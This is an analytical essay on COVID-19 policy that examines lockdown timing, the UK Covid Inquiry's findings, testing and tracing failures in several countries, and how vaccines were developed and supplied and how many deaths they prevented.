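According to Arnold and colleagues, cases grew by about 6% a day after the advice of 16 March and fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. Moving only the lockdown a week earlier would have replaced seven days of growth with seven days of decline, so every later day would have had (0.96/1.06)^7, or about half, as many new cases. Moving both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier would have cut new cases by about three-quarters. An earlier lockdown alone would still have saved many lives, but some of the 23,000 would have been saved by the earlier advice.

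Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report says "could have" and that the paper had not made the scenario clear. He maintained that the finding on timing stood because it rested on all the evidence, not on one model. That is fair, but it does not quite answer the regulator's second point, since an earlier lockdown and earlier action of any kind are different policies with different drawbacks.

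Other critics went further. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact. A writer for UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and concluded that one more week of lockdown could not possibly have halved deaths. But an average over many lockdowns, some of them late, is weak evidence of what an early one would achieve. The scenario behind the 23,000 figure also includes voluntary measures, so someone who doubts that legal compulsion achieved much can still accept that earlier action would have saved thousands of lives.

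The Inquiry suggests that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" avoided. The models give this limited support. Arnold and colleagues found that cases were still growing after the advice, though they took about 12 days to double, and Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below 1. Voluntary measures might have delayed the need for a lockdown, but they would have prevented one only if the country had used the extra time to expand testing and contact tracing.

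Acting early also carried risks, and Hallett accepts that governments often had no good option. She writes that the lockdowns brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed treatment for other illnesses, widened inequalities and damaged mental health. She wants governments to avoid lockdowns if at all possible. A government that shut down the country at every alarming report would do a lot of harm for no benefit. But in this case, waiting probably led to more restriction as well as more death. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week sooner would have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

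### The second wave

In March 2020 ministers could defend their decisions by saying they knew too little about the virus. By autumn they had better data, far more tests and six months' experience, so the second wave is better evidence of whether governments could learn.

The government had plenty of warning before the second wave. The Academy of Medical Sciences called for "intense preparation" in July and August 2020 for a winter resurgence that might be worse than the spring. On 4 July the government lifted most restrictions in England, despite advice that this was high-risk. In August it subsidised restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out. The Inquiry found that ministers had devised the scheme without scientific advice (BBC, 2025). Knock and colleagues estimate that by mid-August the reproduction number was above 1 in every region of England.

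The government responded in small steps, limiting social gatherings to six people on 14 September and introducing local tiers of restrictions on 14 October. These measures slowed the virus in most regions but did not bring the reproduction number below 1. Research Professional News reported in *Study comes as Sage paper says another national lockdown could prevent thousands* that two of the government's scientific advisers, Graham Medley and Matt Keeling, had estimated that a short national lockdown in October could prevent thousands of deaths. Johnson wavered, and England instead entered a four-week lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks that a brief "circuit breaker" in late September or early October might have shortened that lockdown or made it unnecessary. The Irish result is a reason for some caution about this, though there is no comparable evidence that contacts in England were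 already falling.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes how results differed under the other three governments. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later, on 23 October. From August to December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations. In Northern Ireland, advisers wanted six weeks of restrictions and a divided executive agreed to four. Scotland acted quickly with strict local measures, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Population density and chance may have helped Scotland, but the comparison suggests that governments with much the same information could have moved faster.

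Then the Alpha variant, which spread more easily, drove cases up across the country. All four governments did not change their plans to relax the rules over Christmas until infections had reached critical levels, and in January 2021 they reimposed lockdowns and closed the schools. Hallett calls the emergence of such a variant "entirely foreseeable" and repeating the earlier mistakes "inexcusable".

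This last delay was especially wasteful because vaccination had begun in December. In March 2020, preventing an infection might only have postponed it, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. By the winter, however, someone who avoided the virus for a few more months could expect to be vaccinated before being exposed to it.

The governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant arrived that spring, they postponed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated first. But they still had no detailed plan for a variant that could overcome immunity, although their advisers had repeatedly named such a variant as the biggest strategic risk.

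## Testing: a working assay and too few tests

A lockdown treats everybody as possibly infected because the government does not know who is. Testing finds infected people so that they can keep away from others while everyone else carries on more or less as usual. It also measures how far the virus has spread. Laboratories in several countries could detect the coronavirus within weeks of the genome's release, but most governments needed months before they could test enough people to make much difference.

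The standard assay (laboratory procedure) for detecting the COVID-19 virus was PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies chosen stretches of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Scientists can design a PCR assay in days, but using it on a whole population requires much more. A regulator has to permit it, factories have to supply the chemicals (reagents), and someone has to take a swab and get it to a laboratory with free machines. The result has to come back while the patient is still infectious. Tracers then have to find the people the patient met, and the patient and those contacts all have to be able to stay at home.

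Losses at these steps multiply. If testing finds half of infected people, tracers reach 60% of their contacts, and half of those contacts stay at home, then only 15% of all infected people's contacts isolate (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). Even finding every infected person would raise that to 30%.

### The American test kit

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a test kit in mid-January 2020, and the first official US diagnosis came on 20 January, according to an audit by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised it for emergency use.

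Two days later, a CDC scientist's last check on the kits showed a high failure rate, but officials sent them to the country's public laboratories anyway, according to an internal review described in KQED's *CDC Report*. The review also found that the CDC had used the wrong quality control protocols. Within days, laboratories were reporting that the kit gave a positive signal even for clean water. CDC scientists later traced the false signals to two faults. Synthetic viral material had contaminated one component, and a design flaw in another let its ingredients react with each other.

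The watchdog's full report, *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), blames the agency's procedures but credits the CDC with eventually producing a working kit. BuzzFeed News, which obtained documents from the health department's own investigation, put more of the blame on Congress, several administrations and the CDC's leaders. For decades, they had neglected laboratories like the small, underfunded and overburdened one that made the test.

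Hospitals and universities had the skill to make their own tests, so a faulty kit need not have stopped American testing. Normally the FDA let them use such tests without asking. On 4 February the health secretary declared that the emergency justified special authorisations. The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but from then on the FDA expected each laboratory to obtain an authorisation before testing patients for the new virus. The FDA had also misjudged how well the CDC's first test worked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020*.

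Researchers in Seattle showed the harm the rule was doing. They had been collecting nasal swabs for an influenza study, and in late February they tested some for the coronavirus without permission. They soon found it in a teenager who had not travelled abroad, but officials told them to stop testing.

On 26 February federal agencies let laboratories use the CDC kit without its most troublesome component. Three days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests once they had checked them, and to apply for authorisation afterwards. By then more than three weeks had passed since the kits went out, and the CDC had counted only about 500 people tested. Infections that double every four days grow nearly fortyfold in three weeks.

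The FDA did have a reason to be careful, since contagious people go back to work when a test misses their infection. The inspector general's second report, *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), covers the agency's decisions from January to May 2020. It examined 237 developers that sought authorisation, many of which were new to the process and sent in poor applications. When the FDA loosened its rules, it made "calculated decisions" to get more tests into use, as MedTech Dive reported, and accuracy sometimes suffered. The worst case was antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. In March the FDA let companies sell them without authorisation, many unreliable ones went on sale, and in May the agency tightened the rules again. The FDA was too strict in February and, for some products, too lax in March. It was working out its policy during the emergency,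 when either mistake was harmful.

### South Korea's head start

South Korea also confirmed its first case on 20 January. It had worked out its policy beforehand, after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Gulf and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed it. A shortage of tests made the outbreak harder to contain, and it infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the government created a procedure for authorising tests quickly in an emergency, hired more outbreak investigators, and gave them legal power to use card payments and phone locations to trace contacts.

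On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called some 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They asked for a test and promised fast approval. They authorised the first one on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit. Three days later, about 50 laboratories and hospitals were using it and could together run around 3,000 tests a day. Officials accepted less evidence than usual for approval and checked the tests against one another as results came in. Late in February, hospitals and cities opened drive-through centres, where a nurse could swab someone through a car window in about ten minutes.

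| 2020 | South Korea, tests a day | Per million people | United States, tests a day | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 13,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Mid-March | 11,000 | 210 | 15,000 | 45 |
| Late March | 9,000 | 170 | 100,000 | 300 |

These figures are approximate, especially the early American ones, because private laboratories did not yet report consistently. By late March the United States had run more tests than South Korea, even per head, but it also had a much larger epidemic to test for. About one American test in five was then positive, compared with little more than one in a hundred in South Korea. When the share of positives is high, testing is usually reaching only the sickest people and missing many others. South Korea had run its tests while cases were still few enough to follow up individually, but by the time the United States caught up, it had too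 many cases to do that.

South Korea was also lucky that more than half of its early cases came from a single religious congregation, because the authorities could get a membership list and test everyone on it. Its contact tracing was more intrusive than many other countries would accept. The authorisation procedure did not depend on either advantage, and any country with a diagnostics industry could have copied it after 2015.

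### Britain stops and starts again

The United Kingdom had a reliable test in January 2020, but by 27 February its laboratories had reached only about 2,100 tests a day. On 12 March the government stopped testing people with symptoms in the community and reserved the tests for hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), as summarised in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, attributes the halt to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity and finds that it left ministers with little information about transmission and symptoms just as the virus was spreading fastest.

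With so few tests, it was reasonable to keep them for the seriously ill. Officials made their mistake earlier, when they had an assay and about six weeks to find more laboratories to run it but failed to do so. Many universities and research institutes had suitable machines, but there was no arrangement for sending them patients' samples.

In April Hancock promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. Dido Harding, who later ran the national programme, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that a small team in the health department had met the target while working about 20 hours a day. The official count included some 40,000 kits that had been sent out but not necessarily used. Even by that count, capacity had doubled only about every 11 days since 27 February, whereas infections had been doubling every three or four days until the middle of March. The industrial effort was impressive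 but far too slow to keep up with the first wave, and the lockdown brought cases down to a level the laboratories could handle.

NHS Test and Trace began in England on 28 May. Testing, tracing and isolation had a total budget of £37 billion, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025). The programme did not spend all of this, but it was still building laboratories and hiring call-centre staff at emergency prices.

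Care homes waited longest for tests, although their residents were in the greatest danger. *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”* (McNicholls Vale, 2026) reports that bereaved families in Wales criticised the Inquiry's Module 7 report for describing this without explaining who was responsible. Hospitals discharged patients into care homes untested, and Wales did not routinely test care home residents and staff without symptoms until 16 May 2020, later than any other UK nation. The Welsh government said the scientific evidence for such tests was too weak. According to the families, the Inquiry rejected this explanation and pointed to a lack of resources and preparation.

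Hallett made nine recommendations, including a single UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation. The families think this has large implications for the devolved governments. Local public health directors welcome the plan but want a say in it. In their response, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) argues that local teams need data down to postcode level, and recalls how poor access to current data made it very hard to tell whether measures were working.

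### When cases outrun the tracers

Contact tracing works well for a small outbreak and can fail abruptly in a larger one. Take a city whose tracers can deal with 100 new cases a day. With no tracing, each infected person would infect 1.3 others. Tracing every case would prevent 30% of those infections and lower the reproduction number to 0.91. If the tracers reach only a share *f* of the cases, then

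*R* = 1.3 × (1 − 0.3*f*).

| New cases a day | Share traced | Reproduction number | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.91 | Shrinks |
| 130 | 77% | 1.00 | Holds steady |
| 200 | 50% | 1.11 | Grows |
| 400 | 25% | 1.20 | Grows faster |

The tracers are equally competent in every row. When there are fewer than 130 cases a day, they can bring the number down, and their work gets easier each day. Above 130, cases keep rising, and every new case makes the next one less likely to be traced. A brief surge, from a holiday or a few large parties, can push the city above 130 cases a day, and the number will not fall back without more tracers or fewer contacts between people.

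The table assumes that tracers skip the cases they cannot get to. If they work through a queue instead, the result may be worse. At a steady 400 cases a day, the backlog grows by 300 a day. After a week, 2,100 cases are waiting, which is three weeks' work. By the time a tracer phones the newest patient's contacts, most of those who caught the virus will already have passed it on.

England came close to this in autumn 2020. Its test-and-trace service had hired thousands of tracers for the summer, when many of them had almost nothing to do. Cases then rose and the laboratories fell behind. In mid-October, only about 15% of people tested in person got their result within 24 hours, and tracers reached roughly 60% of the contacts patients named, when SAGE had wanted at least 80%. In September, SAGE had already judged that the system was having only a marginal effect on transmission.

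An accident in the same weeks suggests that tracing still did some good. Between 25 September and 2 October, nearly 16,000 positive results did not reach the tracers on time because a spreadsheet ran out of rows. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas where many cases were missed with areas where few were, and estimated that the error led to about 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. If they are right, tracing had more than a marginal effect. The areas may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than most because the number of cases missed in each area was more or less down to chance.

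A phone app can get around a shortage of tracers because it alerts contacts automatically, however many cases there are. England and Wales launched theirs in September 2020, and researchers at Oxford estimated that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases by the end of the year. It could not help people without a suitable phone, and the Inquiry found it served digitally excluded groups poorly.

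### Being able to stay at home

These tools all depend on people isolating when asked, and many workers lost pay if they did. Statutory sick pay was about £96 a week, and the lowest earners did not qualify for it. From 28 September 2020, four months after the tracing service began, people in England on low incomes could claim £500 for isolating, but many who applied did not meet the conditions. The Inquiry found that a lack of financial and practical support made it harder for people to follow the rules, and Hallett recommends reliable payments in any future system.

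Surveys differ widely on how many people complied. Among people who reported symptoms during the first year, fewer than half said they had stayed at home throughout, and only about one in five had asked for a test. Among people who tested positive, around 80% or more said they had isolated fully. People tend to exaggerate their good behaviour, so both isolation figures are probably too high. The gap suggests that people see a positive result as a stronger reason to isolate than symptoms alone. It may also reflect who gets tested, because people who cannot afford to isolate have a good reason to avoid a test.

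### Rapid tests and mass testing

A rapid antigen test, or lateral flow test, detects the virus's proteins on a paper strip. It gives a result in 15 to 30 minutes without a laboratory, which removes several steps from the testing process. But the tests reached households late. The FDA authorised the first one for home use without a prescription on 15 December 2020. England offered everyone two free tests a week from April 2021, after its worst winter wave. The US government did not begin posting free tests to every household that asked until January 2022.

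Part of the delay came from a disagreement about what rapid tests were for. Regulators compared them with PCR, which can detect much smaller amounts of virus, and they did badly by that standard. In Liverpool, where the government began offering tests to the whole city in November 2020, rapid tests found only 40% of the infections that PCR found in people without symptoms, but about 90% of the infections with the most virus. Advocates of rapid testing said the second figure mattered more, because people with a lot of virus are the most likely to infect others, and that a fairly accurate result the same day is more useful than a very accurate one three days later. They were right about screening large numbers of healthy people, but this is a poor argument for letting someone visit a care home after one negative result, because a single missed infection there can kill many people.

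Testing a whole population also produces false alarms. Suppose a city tests a million people, one in 1,000 of whom is infected. The test detects half of the infections and wrongly gives a positive result to one healthy person in 1,000. The city finds 500 infected people, but about 1,000 healthy people also test positive. If one person in 100 is infected, the city finds 5,000 infected people, and the number of false positives is still about 1,000. Mass testing is therefore much more useful in a bad outbreak than a mild one, unless a PCR test follows each positive result.

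Slovakia made the boldest attempt at mass testing. Over the weekend of 31 October 2020, it tested 3.6 million people, about two-thirds of its population, and required anyone without a negative result to stay at home. In the 45 counties it retested a week later, the share of people testing positive had fallen by 58%. Testing alone is unlikely to explain such a steep fall, because the government had also closed secondary schools and restricted movement. Cases were rising again by December, and in February 2021 Slovakia had one of the highest death rates in the world.

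Researchers estimated that Liverpool's voluntary testing scheme cut hospital admissions by about a quarter up to early January 2021, compared with similar areas. Fewer people got tested in the city's poorer districts, where infection was more common and many residents feared losing income if they tested positive.

Rapid tests could also spare people from quarantine. In a trial at about 200 English schools and colleges in spring 2021, half let pupils who had been in contact with an infected person keep coming to class if they tested negative each day. Infections were about as common there as in the schools that sent such pupils home for ten days.

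## Vaccines: fast invention, slower supply

Lockdowns and testing slowed the virus only while people kept them up. Vaccination offered a more lasting defence, and American scientists had designed a vaccine two days after the virus's genome was released. But it took until 25 May 2021, 500 days after the release, for half of American adults to be fully vaccinated.

The vaccine came from Moderna, a company in Massachusetts, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. It contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. Tiny droplets of fat take the mRNA into a person's cells, which then make the coronavirus's spike protein, the part the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system learns to attack the spike and can respond quickly if the person is later exposed to the virus.

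| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Genome posted, 11 January 2020 | Vaccine sequence chosen, 13 January | 2 days |
| First batch and laboratory checks | 13 January | First volunteer injected, 16 March | 63 days |
| Early trials | 16 March | 27 July | 133 days |
| Efficacy trial | 27 July | First result, 16 November | 112 days |
| Further data and review | 16 November | Authorisation by the FDA, 18 December | 32 days |
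| Supply and delivery | 18 December | Half of US adults fully vaccinated, 25 May 2021 | 158 days |

The last row covers all the vaccines in use in the United States, where Moderna was by then one of three suppliers. Supply and delivery took longer than any other single stage, even though factories had started work months before authorisation. The early and late trials combined took longer, at 245 days.

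On 8 December 2020 a British patient became the first person to receive a tested vaccine, Pfizer-BioNTech's, outside a trial. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that a year later 55.9% of the world's people had received one dose and 45.5% two. Getting two doses to half the world's people therefore took longer than inventing and testing the vaccines, and poor countries waited longest.

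Extra money and staff can speed up an efficacy trial only so much. Researchers give half the volunteers the vaccine and the other half a placebo, then wait for enough of them to fall ill in ordinary life. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 170 developed COVID-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Results come sooner when the epidemic is worse, and the American surge of autumn 2020 brought these forward. In a country that had the virus under control, the same trial could have taken years.

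Some researchers wanted to test vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would have required far fewer people than an ordinary trial and taken perhaps a few weeks. Britain ran the first study to infect volunteers with this coronavirus, but not until March 2021. Such a study might have identified a promising vaccine earlier, but because it would have used young, healthy people, it could not have shown how well the vaccine protected older people.

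### The work done before January 2020

The design took two days because researchers had worked out most of it years earlier. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies generally work best against the shape it has beforehand. A spike made on its own tends to spring into the later shape, which makes it a poor target for training the immune system. While working on MERS, NIH researchers and their collaborators found that they could hold the spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with a stiffer one, proline. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes how the same two changes stabilised the spike of the first SARS virus. In January 2020 Moderna and the NIH used them in the new vaccine, and Pfizer and BioNTech did the same in theirs.

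The mRNA method also had a long history. The body tends to treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection and destroy it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that altering some of the RNA's building blocks largely prevented this reaction. Moderna had since tested mRNA vaccines against several other viruses in people, though no regulator had approved one. Oxford University used a different method but also had a head start, because its team adapted a vaccine it was already testing against MERS.

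We shouldn't expect to design a vaccine this quickly for every new pathogen. Scientists had already studied coronaviruses because of SARS and MERS, just as earlier work on yellow fever and dengue helped with Zika, which belongs to the same family. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

### Paying for factories before the results

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. Much of that time is spent limiting the developer's financial risk. A company finishes one phase of trials before it pays for the next, and it builds a large factory only when it is fairly sure it will have a vaccine to sell.

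On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments that would take on much of the companies' financial risk. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the programme in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Officials backed six vaccines that used three technologies. Companies combined trial phases or ran them side by side, did some animal studies during human trials, and drew on data from other vaccines of the same type. They still tested safety and antibody responses in small groups before starting large trials. Meanwhile the government paid for large-scale manufacturing to start, and would have lost the money spent on any vaccine that failed.

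Backing six vaccines made sense because any one of them might fail. If each had a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, backing six instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least one that worked from 30% to 88% (1 − 0.7^6). The real chance was lower because all six targeted the same spike protein and might have failed together. The FDA had authorised three of the six by March 2021 and authorised Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorised those from AstraZeneca and Sanofi.

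Warp Speed deserves less credit for the Pfizer vaccine than for Moderna's. Pfizer took no US government money for development, and BioNTech had support from the German government. The US government gave Pfizer a guaranteed buyer by ordering 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable if the vaccine won authorisation.

The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to a second audit, GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability* (2021). The later total is large for vaccine spending but equals about 1% of the $2 trillion relief law Congress passed in March 2020.

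Britain took a similar approach. Kate Bingham, who chaired its Vaccine Taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the country had to invest before anyone knew which vaccine would work, if any did. Johnson hoped the first success would "have a British flag on it". She replied that her job was to find a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from, and the chances of success were small.

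### What slowed supply

Warp Speed missed its production goal. By 31 January 2021, GAO reports, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. One reason was that supplies arrived late. Staff at one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that normally shipped within a week. For 18 supply contracts, federal officials used the Defense Production Act, which lets them move an order to the front of a supplier's queue. They also sped up visas for foreign engineers and arranged to lend 16 defence staff to two plants that were short of quality inspectors.

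Some factories also produced less than planned. AstraZeneca's vaccine grows in living cells, and at a plant in Belgium each batch yielded much less than the company had expected. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to the European Union in the first quarter of 2021, though officials had counted on at least 80 million. In Baltimore, a contractor making two vaccines in one plant let ingredients of one contaminate the other, which ruined about 15 million doses.

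In the first weeks, though, the United States had more doses than it used. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but on 30 December the CDC counted only 2.8 million doses given out of 12.4 million delivered. State officials often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when, and GAO had been asking for a national distribution plan since September. The rollout then improved quickly. By 27 March 2021 Americans had received 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or 82%, and the government expected to have enough for every adult by the end of May.

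Britain had little capacity of its own to manufacture vaccines before the pandemic. Alexandra Jones, a senior civil servant, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that even "fill and finish", the work of putting a vaccine into vials, was very limited. A government that depends on foreign factories in an emergency may find that the host countries' governments want the doses first.

### The case for buying more capacity

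Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues argue in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that governments should have spent far more on manufacturing. They estimate that the capacity to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year (one course vaccinates one person) was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have brought widespread vaccination forward by more than four months, and each extra course would still have been worth $576 to $989.

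Companies had little reason to build that much capacity. A manufacturer earns roughly the same from a dose sold in March as from one sold in December, but the person waiting for it may die in between. Suppose 5.4 billion people need vaccinating. Factories that make 3 billion courses a year will take about 22 months, and factories that make 4 billion will take about 16. Much of the capacity then stands idle, so a company that built the larger set would pay for the extra factories without selling any more vaccine. Only a government, or several together, has reason to pay to finish sooner.

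When the article appeared in early 2021, manufacturers were already short of filters, lipids and trained staff, so a new factory might simply have taken these from an existing one. The argument is stronger for the spring of 2020, when suppliers would have had time to expand too. Nobody knew then whether any vaccine would work, but even with a one-in-five chance of success, a course worth $576 would have had an expected value of about $115, still well above its price. The totals also depend on how one values lives and lost output, but those values would have to change a great deal to reverse the conclusion.

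### How many deaths vaccines prevented

Published estimates of the deaths prevented worldwide run from about 2.5 million to about 20 million.

The highest estimate of deaths prevented comes from Watson and colleagues, who modelled the epidemic in 185 countries, excluding China. They fitted the model to each country's deaths to estimate how readily the virus was spreading at each point, given people's behaviour and the restrictions in force. Then they ran the model again without vaccines and compared the deaths. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Using excess deaths, the estimate was 19.8 million, or 63% of the 31.4 million deaths expected without vaccines. About four-fifths of those saved were vaccinated people whom the vaccine protected directly. The rest benefited because vaccination reduced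 the spread.

The model's scenario without vaccines is unrealistic. Rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 largely because their people were vaccinated. In the model they lift restrictions anyway, and neither governments nor the public respond as deaths climb to 31.4 million in a year, more than the 22.1 million excess deaths that WHO estimates for 2020 to 2023. Real governments would have kept or brought back restrictions, and people would have stayed at home out of fear. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for these responses because they thought nobody could predict them. Some of the 19.8 million are therefore better thought of as people who would have survived without vaccines but spent more months in lockdown. The model also uses a rather high death toll, about 18 million by December 2021, whereas Msemburi and colleagues put excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million.

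Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, arrive at 2.5 million for a period four times as long, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They do not simulate an epidemic. In essence, they calculate for each age group:

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × chance of infection × risk that infection kills × share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents.

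Modest changes in these inputs can together make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose a million people aged about 70 are vaccinated. If 30% of them would otherwise catch the virus, 2% of those infected would die and the vaccine prevents 75% of those deaths, it saves 4,500 lives. If the figures are 60%, 3% and 90%, it saves 16,200. Ioannidis and colleagues chose cautious values, including low fatality rates and a vaccine that prevents 75% of deaths before the Omicron variant and 50% afterwards. They also left out the lives saved by slowing the spread of the virus, but this accounts for only about 4 million of the 17 million difference between the two estimates. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died.

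Hallett cites a study which found that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. That would be nearly a fifth of the 2.5 million lives that Ioannidis and colleagues estimate vaccines saved worldwide, though the two countries have less than 1% of the world's people. Britain's old population and early vaccination can hardly explain so large a share, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong. The true global figure probably lies between 2.5 million and 19.8 million, since the lower estimate uses cautious inputs throughout and the higher one assumes that, without vaccines, nobody would have reacted to the deaths.

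### The British Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 4 report, on vaccines and treatments, on 16 April 2026 (*Inquiry Module Reports*). Its findings are much more favourable than those on the lockdowns. Hallett counts vaccines among the pandemic's success stories and credits decades of earlier research, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, the temporary taskforces, and a regulator that found quicker ways to review the evidence. By July 2021 between 82% and 90% of adults in each of the four nations had received at least one dose, though uptake was lower in poorer areas and among some ethnic minorities.

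Hallett's other success story is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial in March 2020 to test treatments in hospitals, and on 16 June they announced that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals already stocked it, so doctors could begin using it that day, nearly six months before the first vaccination. Hallett cites estimates that it had saved 22,000 lives in the United Kingdom and a million worldwide by March 2021. The global number must be very approximate, but the trial shows how much time a country can save when it already has the countermeasure in stock.

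The report is more critical of manufacturing. It found that Britain entered the pandemic without enough capacity to make drugs and vaccines (Tonkin, 2026, *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out*). Hallett writes that the country must not allow the capability it had in 2020 "to wither". Her five recommendations include a standing panel of experts to oversee preparations, faster access to patient records for the regulators who monitor safety, and better payments for the small minority whom a vaccine injured.

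The government closed the Vaccine Taskforce in September 2022. The Office for Life Sciences' *Vaccine Onshoring Programme Monitoring Report 2022/23* (2025) found that only about £94.5 million of the £429.5 million set aside for domestic manufacturing and supply was legally committed. The American company Catalent took over a new national vaccine manufacturing centre before it was finished. Clive Dix, who led the taskforce after Bingham, wrote that Catalent had mothballed the centre, The Independent reported. The position has since improved with the opening of a Moderna plant in Oxfordshire in 2025, which is meant to supply up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. In 2026 the government also published a £1 billion preparedness strategy, in which it promised better access to vaccines, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. The government replied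 to Hallett's recommendations on 16 October.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In June 2021 the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, backed a plan called the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020, counting from the genome's release.

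Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimate that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths, and that extra manufacturing and health-care capacity in poorer countries would have raised the total to 11 million. Several of them had worked with Watson, and their model has a similar weakness. If vaccines had arrived in April, governments would probably have lifted restrictions sooner, and the virus would have reached more of the people still waiting for a dose.

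Moderna took 65 days to get from the virus's genome to its first trial volunteer. At that speed, a 100-day target would leave 35 days for trials that took 245 days in 2020. Developers could produce the first batch somewhat faster, but there still wouldn't be time for a full efficacy trial. Regulators would have to authorise a vaccine based on antibody levels in a small trial and the safety record of earlier vaccines of the same type. They already do something like this when manufacturers update influenza vaccines each year. For a new virus, this would be defensible only if researchers had already tested a vaccine against a close relative, so the plan depends on developing prototypes for the main virus families in advance. A country that met the target would still have most of the manufacturing and delivery ahead of it, which was the longest stage for COVID-19.

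The United States has since cut back its work on mRNA vaccines, one of the fastest technologies. On 5 August 2025 its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls this a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, and that the money should go to vaccines that hold up better as viruses mutate. He was partly right, since protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months. But protection against dying of it lasts longer, and in an emergency mRNA's main advantage is speed. That spring, his department had funded vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses, which manufacturers have to grow before they can make any doses.

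Some federal money is going into drugs instead. In August 2026 the health department's preparedness agency raised a prize fund for antivirals that work against whole families of viruses to $150 million (ASPR, *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners*, 2026). Such a drug could be in stock before an outbreak, as dexamethasone was. The first nine winners receive $2.5 million each. All are working on the virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, and none on coronaviruses or influenza.

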